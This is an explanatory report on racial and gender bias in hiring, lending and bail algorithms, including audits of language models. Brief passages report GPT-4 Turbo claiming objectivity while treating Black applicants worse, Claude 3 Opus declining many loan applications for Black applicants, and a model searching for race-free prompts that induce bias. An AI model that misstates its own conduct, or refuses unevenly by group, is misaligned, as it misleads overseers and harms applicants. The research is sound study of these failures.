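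An audit of a language model can list the individual decisions that changed with the name, which an audit of employers can't. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two résumés in 1,396 pairs, favoring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model did so in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, although its net gap was only three points. Since the changes ran in both directions, some probably reflect quirks of particular names, but they still harm the applicants who are turned down.

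A name-swapping audit detects only bias that enters through names. As Gaebler and colleagues point out, a model that deleted names and pronouns before scoring would pass, whatever other proxies it used.

### Why models might lean the other way

Most of the newer chat models do not favor White names, although the embedding models did and developers presumably train both on much the same web text. This is not what we would expect if language models simply absorbed employers' behavior from the web. Web text may be a poor record of that behavior, since rejections are mostly not made public, while careers pages, diversity statements and articles condemning discrimination are common. A model might therefore learn the norm that employers profess more readily than the pattern in their callbacks. Karvonen and Marks's results are compatible with this, since text from careers pages was among the details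 that led models to prefer Black and female candidates. Among Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers, by contrast, the equal-opportunity statement made no difference. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, and it does not account for GPT-3.5's result.

Gao and colleagues favor a different explanation, the further training that follows the initial learning from text. The people who compare a model's answers during this training may, by their own judgment or under the developer's guidelines, penalize any hint of prejudice against minorities and overlook a slight bias in their favor. Gao and colleagues note that the race and gender gaps tend to rise and fall together across models, as they would if one kind of training affected both. They also point to the change after 2023, especially in OpenAI's models, which went from favoring White names to favoring Black names and then to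 no clear preference. This could look like a deliberate correction that went too far at first.

The evidence for a change between generations is weak because it depends on a single 2023 model, GPT-3.5, whose bias varied with the task. It favored White and male names when Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, but women and minorities when Gaebler and colleagues asked it to summarize and rate applications from teachers. Several other 2023 models in the teaching audit also favored women and minorities. Size may matter as much as date. Of two Llama models that Meta released four months apart in 2024, the smaller favored Black names by 3.01 points and the larger by a negligible 0.16. That difference is bigger than the one between OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 models. The direct test would be to run the same audit on one model before and after its preference training, but neither team did so.

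A screener trained on one firm's decisions can still be expected to inherit human bias, because those decisions are its labels. But human bias is a poor guide to the direction or size of a general-purpose language model's bias. An employer who assumed that such a model would disadvantage Black applicants, and adjusted in their favor to compensate, could make the unequal treatment worse. Gao and colleagues argue that a preference in either direction violates equal treatment. A small preference for Black names at one company also does not help an applicant whom a different company ignored.

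### People who take a biased model's advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested whether a recruiter with the final say would catch a model's bias. The researchers asked 528 people to screen equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates for 16 occupations. Some decisions came with recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial preferences the researchers controlled. Some of those preferences resembled estimates of bias in real systems, and others were hypothetical.

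Without AI recommendations, or with recommendations that favored no group, people chose candidates of every race at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one group, people favored it too, in up to 90% of cases. Thinking the advice was poor or unimportant did not reliably stop them from following it. Before the screening, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links a racial group with high or low status. Taking the test first could raise by 13% the chance of choosing candidates who went against common stereotypes.

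The equal rates without AI are surprising given decades of audits showing that employers prefer White names. These participants knew they were in a study and had no vacancy to fill, so they may have been following the norm they would profess if asked. If so, the experiment shows that a model's advice can pull people away from that norm even when they are able to follow it. It doesn't show how much the same advice would influence a hurried manager who already has a bias. In a real company, hiring records would attribute all these choices to the recruiter, and a developer who later trained a screening model on them would copy the first model's bias along with the recruiter's.

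## Résumé screeners trained on recruiters' choices

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual example of a screening model that inherited bias from hiring records. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from five anonymous people who spoke to Reuters for *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built programs that rated job candidates from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and trained them on ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, mostly by men.

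The models learned to recognize about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, and indirectly favored men by rewarding verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. By 2015 Amazon knew that its ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. It edited the programs to ignore those particular terms, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

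Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company gave up on the tool because it could not rule out further discrimination. Dastin reports that the models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, that the results were almost random, and that executives lost hope. It is unclear whether the tool affected anyone. Amazon said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked.

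Dastin also doesn't say what label the models learned to predict. This matters because a mostly male set of résumés does not by itself teach a model to penalize women. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied, and Amazon interviewed 10% of each. A model trained to predict interviews would learn to give the word "women's" no weight. But if the engineers had trained the models to look for résumés like those of the 90 men and 10 women interviewed, without comparing them with the rejected ones, words found only on women's résumés would be rare among the examples. Those words could then count against an applicant, even though the interview decisions had been even-handed.

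The American Civil Liberties Union's explanation is of this second kind. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman argues that a model looking for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. This is an inference, and Goodman writes that "presumably" few Amazon engineers had attended the two colleges. The Amazon case is good evidence that a screener can learn to penalize women, but it doesn't establish that Amazon's recruiters penalized them.

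### Inconsistent recruiters as accidental experiments

A model trained on the records of biased recruiters may not be biased itself. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, Cowgill (2019) argues that this depends on how consistent the recruiters were. A recruiter who usually passes over one kind of candidate may still interview a few of them because of a good mood or some other accident. Cowgill compares these lapses to inadvertent A/B tests, since they show how the neglected candidates perform when interviewed.

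In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview. Suppose one has an unconventional background and would pass the interview 60% of the time, while the other is conventional and would pass 30% of the time. The recruiter tends to prefer the conventional one. Everyone who passes gets an offer. A developer then trains a model to predict offers, counting everyone who had no interview as a failure, and uses it to make the same choice. For 1,000 pairs of candidates, the results are:

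| Recruiter picks the unconventional candidate | Offers to unconventional candidates | Offers to conventional candidates | Recruiter's total | Model always picks | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 300 | 300 | Conventional | 300 |
| 20% of the time | 120 | 240 | 360 | Conventional | 300 |
| 40% of the time | 240 | 180 | 420 | Unconventional | 600 |

If the recruiter always picks the conventional candidate, the model does the same. If the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate 20% of the time, the model does worse than the recruiter because it eliminates these lapses, which were producing good hires. At 40%, unconventional candidates receive more offers despite having fewer interviews, so the model reverses the bias and favors them. The reversal occurs when the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate more than a third of the time. In general, this share must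 exceed *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁), where *p*₁ is the pass rate for the disfavored candidate and *p*₀ is the pass rate for the favored one.

The formula also shows that the remedy is limited. With pass rates of 33% and 30%, the recruiter would have to pick the disfavored candidate almost 48% of the time for the model to correct the bias. With equal pass rates the threshold is 50%, so the model would turn any preference into a fixed rule. Correspondence audits create equal candidates, and favoring one of them is the plainest case of discrimination. Inconsistency can therefore correct a bias that makes the employer miss good workers, but not a preference between equal candidates.

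The result also depends on the label. A model trained on interview invitations would learn only that the recruiter picked the unconventional candidate 40% of the time and the conventional one 60%, so it would always choose the conventional one. The recruiter's inconsistency helps only if the records also show what happened next. A developer who left out the people who weren't interviewed, instead of counting them as failures, would recover the true pass rates of 60% and 30% from either of the last two rows.

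Interviewers may also be biased. If they failed half of the unconventional candidates who deserved to pass, the recorded pass rates for conventional and unconventional candidates would be equal. The model would then not learn to choose the unconventional candidates, who are better, however inconsistent a recruiter who preferred conventional ones was. Cowgill thinks recruiters may be inconsistent enough about college majors or grades for a model to correct their bias, but too consistent about race or gender.

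Cowgill also warns against judging a model by the sign of its weights. A model that penalizes a trait can still help people with that trait if recruiters penalized it more. By this reasoning, the penalty on the word "women's" doesn't show whether women would have fared better or worse with Amazon's tool than with its recruiters.

### A field experiment with software engineers

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on applications from the previous four years, labeling applicants who received an offer as successes and everyone else as failures. Over about a year, the model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 got an interview automatically. The other half went to the usual human screeners,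 who didn't know the model's predictions. Interviewers and candidates didn't know about the experiment.

The screeners interviewed about 50% of the model's candidates in their half. Automatic interviews in the other half raised the figure by 30 percentage points, to about 80%, and most of the rest had withdrawn. The extra 30% are candidates the model approved and the screeners would have rejected. Their pass rate, the extra offers in the automatic half divided by the extra interviews, was 37%, or about 11 more offers for every 100 candidates the model approved. Cowgill estimates that they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose. About 87% of those with offers accepted, and once hired they added and deleted more lines of code per day, a crude measure of productivity.

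For the automatic half, the company also told screeners that the model had recommended the candidate and asked whether they agreed. Excluding candidates who had withdrawn, screeners agreed in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when they didn't know about the recommendation. They would have gained little by disagreeing, because their ratings did not help predict interview results once the model's score was known. Participants in the University of Washington study deferred similarly to racially biased advice.

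The company made an offer to everyone who passed, so the extra hires did not displace anyone. But because the model could only add interviews, the experiment does not show which candidates the model would have rejected if it had replaced the screeners.

Cowgill writes that the benefits came from nontraditional candidates, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral or previous experience, and that the model also increased hiring of women and racial minorities. The strongest effects reportedly came from candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. These claims appear in the abstract and introduction, but the 2020 draft's sections on differences between candidates and on the role of noise contain only headings. Cowgill's (2026) curriculum vitae doesn't list the paper among selected publications or work under review. The experiment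 is good evidence that the model found capable people whom the screeners rejected, but the evidence that inconsistency made this possible is much weaker.

### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

Accidental experiments are inefficient, because a recruiter's lapses don't occur where information is most needed. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, simulated an algorithm that experiments on purpose. They used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters had rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only 10% of interviews led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained their algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them select as many later applicants for interviews as the recruiters had.

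The supervised model estimates the chance that an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. It learns only from applicants the recruiters interviewed, because counting the rest as failures would confuse the recruiters' decisions with the applicants' quality. It then picks the applicants with the highest estimates.

The alternative is a contextual bandit, named after the slot machines that a gambler has to try in order to learn which pays best. It starts from the same estimate and adds an exploration bonus:

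score = estimated chance of a hire + 1.96 × √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*))

Here *x* is the list of the applicant's characteristics, *x̄* is the average, and *V* measures how much those characteristics have varied in the training data. The square root raises the scores of applicants unlike those the company has already interviewed, and it shrinks as the company interviews more people like them. If the only input were one rare trait, the root for an applicant who had it would be roughly 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of people in the training data with the trait. With 100 such people, the root is 0.10, so an applicant with a 10% estimated chance would score about 0.30. With 400, the root is 0.05 and the score falls to about 0.20, unless the new interviews have changed the estimate.

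The formula doesn't single out race, and an unusual degree or work history also earns a bonus. Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average, but the two algorithms chose very different people:

| | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired, of those interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants in the test period | 13.3% | 34% | – |
| Recruiters' choices | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
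| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Bandit | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The supervised model roughly tripled the hiring rate and more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees. It had few successful Black and Hispanic applicants to learn from, since they made up under 5% of the company's hires, or fewer than 30 people in more than three years.

When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the bandit's inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and its hiring rate fell slightly. They also tried making the supervised model's selections match the makeup of the applicant pool, which cut its estimated hiring rate to about 10%. They believe this happened because the model had to fill the quota from each batch of 100 applicants, regardless of how strong the candidates were.

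Another model, trained on decision labels, learned to predict the recruiters' interview choices. It imitated them fairly well, ranking an interviewed applicant above a rejected one 77% of the time. But among interviewed applicants, those with higher scores were no more likely to be hired. Li and colleagues had this model and the supervised one each pick half of the interviewees. The company had hired 7% of those picked only by the imitation model and 17% of those picked only by the supervised model.

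The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from interviewed applicants with similar records. The bandit would have picked about 550 Black and Hispanic applicants in the test period, but recruiters had interviewed only about 210, so the estimate for the larger group relies on results from a much smaller one.

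The method would also mislead if recruiters had noticed strengths or weaknesses missing from the data. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were far more lenient than others. If recruiters had noticed such things, the strictest ones should have chosen the best candidates, but their choices did no better than other recruiters' choices. Random assignment also makes it possible to identify borderline applicants, whom only a lenient recruiter would interview. The company hired 8.5% of those with above-median bandit scores and 6.3% of the others, a difference in the expected direction but well within the margin of error.

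A live bandit might also select fewer Black and Hispanic applicants over time. In the simulation, the algorithm could learn only from interviews that recruiters had actually held, so its bonuses shrank more slowly than they would in live use.

### When the target is another human decision

Both studies replace the recruiter's judgment with the interviewers'. At the company Li and colleagues studied, interviewers graded candidates on technical skill, communication and "cultural fit", and the hiring team voted on whether to make an offer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments may be biased. They say they are testing whether algorithms can improve the company's decisions by its own standards.

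The main finding holds up well on those terms. Recruiters were passing over people whom their colleagues would probably have hired, and this is true even if those colleagues were prejudiced. If interviewers marked down Black and Hispanic candidates, the bandit's 27% would understate the ability of the candidates it chose.

Whether the algorithms found better workers is less certain. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 hires and promotion records for 233. Hires who scored highly on the model imitating the recruiters were less likely to get top ratings. The bandit's scores predicted promotion but had no clear relationship with ratings. Managers decide both ratings and promotions, so both could reflect the same bias as the interviewers' decisions. Li and colleagues also trained the algorithms on offers instead of hires, so that the data no longer depended on whether applicants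 accepted, though it still depended on managers' decisions. The results were similar, with a Black and Hispanic share below 2% for the supervised model and about 15% for the bandit.

The problem most undermines the idea that exploration can cure inherited bias, because exploration fills gaps in the outcomes without revealing whether those outcomes were fair. Suppose two groups are equally able, but interviewers pass 30% of one and 20% of the other. The bandit would interview enough of the second group to estimate the 20% accurately, its exploration bonus for that group would shrink, and it would then favor the first group with more confidence than before. In simulations where Li and colleagues lowered a minority group's hiring rate, the bandit selected far fewer of its members, and it would have done the same if prejudiced interviewers had caused the drop.

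Training a screener to predict an outcome outside the company, such as applicants' later employment, avoids dependence on one set of interviewers. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment with an AI tool that assesses job interviews, found that the tool predicted applicants' later employment substantially better than human recruiters did. But later employment also depends on employers' decisions, and correspondence audits have found a preference for White names at many companies. A model trained to predict later employment could still learn a bias that employers share.

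## A student lender's model built to replicate its underwriters

A lender has a better outcome label than an employer, because repayment doesn't depend on a manager's opinion. Yet Massachusetts alleges that Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans, designed one of its models to reproduce the company's earlier decisions. The allegation comes from the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement that ended the state's investigation in July 2025. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law. No court tested the evidence, so the account of Earnest's conduct that follows is the state's allegation.

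### Overrides that nobody recorded

Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015. A model scored each application and recommended whether to approve it and at what interest rate. Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception, but in practice underwriters could override the model on both approval and price until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on when they should do so and no practice of recording overrides. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to balance them. An underwriter might give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm, on the theory that certain careers lead to high incomes. Applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different results.

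In internal messages, underwriters were sometimes unsure whether to approve an application, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that some underwriters were misapplying adjustments. The state doesn't specify the biases, which may have had nothing to do with race, but some staff evidently knew that a decision could depend on which underwriter made it.

The refinancing model also rested on human judgment. It was a scorecard, and people chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default. Until September 13, 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. An applicant with a spotless record could therefore lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. The state alleges that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than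 White ones, in both approvals and loan terms, but gives no figures.

Unlike the postcode in the earlier example, a college's default rate may be a real indicator of risk. Whether that justifies using it is a question of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The state alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025), a law firm's commentary, treats this failure to test as the real complaint, but the state also alleges that every use of the default rate broke federal lending law.

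### From one loan product to the next

In 2019 Earnest started making new student loans. The state alleges that Earnest designed the model for these loans "in part or in whole" to replicate its refinancing decisions. The state doesn't describe the training data or claim to have measured a racial gap in the new model's results. If Earnest did replicate its earlier decisions, it may have been because a lender launching a product has no repayment records for it.

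If those decisions served as labels, the labels combined the scorecard's output with the underwriters' overrides. By 2019 Earnest had stopped using the cohort default rate in the refinancing model, and the period of free overrides had ended. A model trained on the older decisions could have reproduced the effects of both, using an applicant's college or its rank as a proxy for the default rate. Because there was no record of the overrides, a developer would have had trouble separating them from the other decisions.

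The reasons Earnest recorded for refusing applicants were also unreliable. A lender has to give a refused applicant specific reasons, and Earnest's employees chose these from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out educational variables that the models used, so employees picked another available reason. A developer who used these records to learn why Earnest had refused people would have learned some false reasons.

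Earnest had a fair-lending policy, and its compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that any new underwriting criterion complied with it. The officer never received one. This resembles an institution whose staff don't follow its rules, but it differs from St George's, where a manager allegedly told a subordinate to keep the discrimination quiet. The state alleges only that Earnest "knew or should have known" its practices were unlawful, which could be true even if nobody had checked whether they were lawful.

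Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and to test its models for fair lending every year, with extra tests after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also review human underwriting decisions annually, document them and keep the records for at least four years. It may no longer use the cohort default rate or a school's rank in any model. The settlement does not specify how large a gap in the test results must be before Earnest has to act.

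Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders. It agreed to drop that rule and to ensure that no underwriting model would replicate it.

### Training on repayment instead

A lender could instead train its model on repayment, but it has no repayment records for people it refused. This is the selective-labels problem that D'Amour met in microlending. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) used credit records for 50 million Americans to work around it in two ways. One was to check whether people whose mortgage applications had failed defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among people who did get mortgages, defaults on other debts were closely related to mortgage defaults.

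The other method used government examinations of how well banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, so some applicants who would have narrowly missed out get a mortgage. Their later repayments show how risky borderline applicants are. The method is much less informative about people whom a bank would have refused at any time.

Even with good repayment data, a model can predict less accurately for some groups. Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% less accurate at predicting default for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They measured accuracy as the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. They estimate that the random error in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as the error in other applicants' scores. The main reason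 is thin credit files, which contain few loans or a short history and so give a model little information.

Noise alone can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan. Suppose the average applicant has a 10% risk of default and a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 6%. Two applicants each have a true risk of 2%, and their scores happen to be accurate. A sensible lender would still average each score with the 10% risk of applicants in general. If both true risk and noise follow bell curves, the score should get a weight of 1/(1 + *r*²), where *r* is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of true risk.

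| | *r* | Weight on the score | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 × 2 + 0.20 × 10 = 3.6% | Approve |
| Thin file | 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 10 = 6.4% | Refuse |

Nobody in this example is prejudiced, and the repayment data are accurate. (If the average applicant were a good enough risk to approve, noise could instead help some poor risks get loans.) Blattner and Nelson estimate that in the actual mortgage market, equally precise scores would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half, without any change in people's underlying risk.

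Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group and also tried giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training. Neither step narrowed the difference in accuracy much, either in simple models or in machine-learning models with hundreds of features. They also point out that unequal access to credit produces unequal credit files later. A loan officer's prejudice can therefore affect a model that was never trained on the officer's decisions, because people the officer refused have less credit history.

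More powerful prediction can even widen the gap between groups. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on American mortgages with traditional and machine-learning models and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. In their simulated credit market, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates between groups. Most of the effect came from the model's greater flexibility in relating permitted inputs to risk rather than from working out race through proxies, so removing every proxy would have left most of it in place.

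### Lenders that automated the decision

Evidence from real lenders is more disputed. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that guarantee many American home loans. These companies charge lenders set fees for taking on default risk, so a lender can't easily cite that risk to justify charging one borrower a higher rate than another in the same fee category. Black and Latino borrowers still paid more. Bartlett and colleagues estimated the extra cost, including on government-insured loans, at over $450 million a year. In their 2019 working paper, they had estimated it at $765 million, with gaps of 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on purchase loans and 3.6 on refinancing.

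Online fintech lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, had gaps about as large as other lenders' on the Fannie and Freddie loans, but smaller ones on some government-insured loans. The remaining gaps may exist because lenders set prices partly by what a borrower will accept. Repayment labels would not correct that, because the model would be estimating something other than risk.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that discrimination played a smaller role in approvals. Differences in observable risk, such as credit scores and loan size relative to home value, explained most of the racial gap in refusals. Risk factors missing from the data seemed to explain at least some of the remaining one or two percentage points. This finding is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's because the paper takes credit scores as given, while they study how accurate those scores are.

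*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* is harder to reconcile with the other two. It reports gaps in access to credit between minority and otherwise identical White borrowers, even when the same loan officer handled both, but almost no gap in cost. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost. Automation seems to reduce unequal refusals more reliably than unequal prices, though lenders that automate may differ in other ways.

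### The same mortgage file with a different race

A general-purpose language model can show racial bias in lending decisions without being trained on loan records. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, combining two stated races, Black and White, with three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the applicant was listed as Black, and interest rates 35 basis points higher. Being listed as Black lowered the chance of approval as much as a drop of about 120 points in credit score. The gaps were largest for applicants with weak credit.

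The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo directly whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, and got the response that it relied on objective criteria. So a model's decisions, like an employer's, can conflict with its stated norms.

All eight models in the study, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and were available in April 2024, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, though not all showed a gap in approvals. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for 74% of the applications that listed a Black applicant and nearly all of those that listed a White one. If a lender had used it, refusals meant to avoid discrimination would have led to different treatment of the two groups.

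Lenders would rarely state an applicant's race in a prompt. When only names signaled race, the gaps in GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations fell to 1.3 percentage points in approval and 10 basis points in interest rate. Bowen and colleagues' slides from January 2026 also compare recommendations with the outcomes of 1,000 loans that lenders had made. After allowing for credit quality, the interest rates recommended for Black borrowers were 43 basis points higher when the model was given their race, and not significantly different when it wasn't. Black and White borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, but the margin of error on that comparison is about eight percentage points either way, and the sample excludes everyone whom lenders refused.

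Bowen and colleagues then added the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 14. The instruction also lowered the rates recommended for White applicants by about 11 basis points, so it did more than remove the effect of race. Telling the model to comply with fair-lending laws worked less well and removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

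Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, suspect that such an instruction may hide a bias without removing it. They found racial gaps in the loan terms that several openly available models recommended, and reduced those gaps by a third on average by altering the models' internal representations of race. The gaps didn't always favor the same group. At low credit scores, one small Mistral model recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants but was also more confident about approving them.

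Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) give the suspicion some support in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They tested newer open models on mortgage applications that differed only in the name and found practically no gap in approvals. (Cook and Kazinnik had stated race outright, a stronger signal.) But the models still represented the difference internally, and amplifying that representation could reverse decisions. Another language model searched for prompts that would create a gap and found several that never mentioned race, including some that told the underwriting model to favor applicants who resembled successful past borrowers.

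A test of the final decision can also miss bias earlier in the process. *MortarBench (2026)* tested mortgage agents built on seven models by having them read bank statements and identify deposits from abroad. The agents labeled 15.7% of transfers from people with English names as foreign. For non-English names the figure was about 58 percentage points higher, although only the name had changed. Rewriting Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters reduced the difference but did not remove it. An underwriter who received only the agent's summary would see an applicant with foreign income and have no reason to suspect that the label came from the name.

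## New York bail: judges' disparities and models trained on outcomes

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge is supposed to predict what the defendant would do if released, not assess guilt or choose a punishment. In most American states, judges consider both whether the defendant would miss a court date and whether they would commit a new crime, but New York law told judges to consider only the first. Judges also may not treat defendants differently because of race, even if race would help the prediction. Under these rules, two defendants who are equally likely to return should have the same chance of release, which is an unusually exact norm. Court records show which released defendants came back, so a developer can train a model on that outcome.

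*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 554,689 cases from data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in these cases, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Judges often set a sum of money as bail instead of ordering jail outright, and the paper counts defendants who can't pay as jailed. Because the data can't show whether jailed defendants would have returned to court, the share failing to appear if everyone had been released could have been anywhere from 11%, if all the jailed defendants would have returned, to 38%, if none would.

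Some recent methods are designed to make such a range useful. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of possible values for the risk of especially bad outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does something similar for an algorithm's accuracy and fairness when judges see information that the algorithm lacks. To get a single answer, the paper has to assume that judges' choices among people with the same records were unrelated to those people's risk.

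### Lenient and strict judges

New York's courts make it possible to learn more without that assumption, because judges rotated through the courtrooms and a defendant's judge depended mostly on who was on duty. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, the next fifth 76.3% and the strictest fifth 60.6%. The extra defendants whom stricter judges jailed should therefore resemble defendants whom lenient judges released and whose behavior is on record.

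Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the released defendants to predict failure to appear from age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They then took the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and used the model to select which of them to jail to match the release rate of the next most lenient fifth. These extra detainees could all come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but the judges in the second group had taken only a third of theirs from that 12%. Those judges' stricter decisions reduced failures to appear by 9.9%, while the model's selections would have reduced them by 20.1%. The comparison doesn't require guessing whether jailed defendants would have appeared, because the model selects only from people whom judges had released.

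Estimating the effect of replacing the judges' decisions entirely requires a guess about how some jailed people would have behaved if released, since the model would release people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues first assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with the same records. In that simulation, the model could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 42% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

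The assumption would overstate the model's advantage if judges could see signs of risk missing from the files, such as a gang tattoo. As a worst case, the researchers supposed that everyone whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court. The model's advantage then shrank to 14.4% fewer failures to appear or 18.5% fewer people in jail. In both simulations, judges always follow the model, which real judges might not do.

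The effect on race depended on how the model's scores were used. Black and Hispanic people made up 82.0% of defendants and a larger share of those in jail:

| Rule, at the judges' release rate | Change in failures to appear | Black share of jail | Hispanic share of jail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Model alone | −24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% | 90.1% |
| Model, keeping the judges' racial mix | −24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
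| Model, equal release rates for each group | −23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% | 82.0% |

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a court could reduce both failures to appear and racial disparities, and the last row supports them. But the reduction in disparities comes from a constraint that people would have to impose. With the model alone, the share of Black defendants in jail would have risen from about 31% to 32%, while the share of defendants who were neither Black nor Hispanic would have fallen from about 16% to 15%. Before rounding, the gap would have widened by about three percentage points. Equal release rates can also conflict with equal treatment at equal risk.

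### Comparing defendants with the same risk

To find out whether the judges themselves met the norm, one has to compare equally risky defendants of different races. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, did this for 595,186 cases and 268 judges from the same city and years. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Allowing for differences between courtrooms and dates reduced the gap to 6.8 points. Some of that could be legitimate if Black defendants were more likely to miss court or be rearrested, which the researchers together call misconduct. (New York's rule covers only missed court dates, but the researchers report that their main finding holds under other definitions.)

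Their method needs only the average risk of misconduct for each race, not a prediction for every jailed defendant. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate for each race in that judge's caseload would be that race's average risk. No judge did so, but some released a large majority. For each race, Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. The misconduct rate tended to rise with the release rate, and they extended this trend to a release rate of 100%. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, a companion paper (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), gives the resulting estimates of average risk as 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

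The rest is arithmetic. With approximate release and misconduct rates for the whole city, it looks like this:

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 760 | 690 |
| Released, with misconduct | 205 | 235 |
| Released, without misconduct | 555 | 455 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
| Release rate among those who would | 205 / 346 = 59% | 235 / 436 = 54% |
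| Release rate among those who would not | 555 / 654 = 85% | 455 / 564 = 81% |

Judges released white defendants more often in both of the last two rows, by about five and four points. Averaged over all defendants, the unwarranted disparity is 4.6 points, or two-thirds of the seven-point gap in release rates. Arnold and colleagues' own most conservative estimate is 4.2 points of a 6.8-point gap. They also estimate that 87% of the judges released white defendants at a higher rate than equally risky Black defendants.

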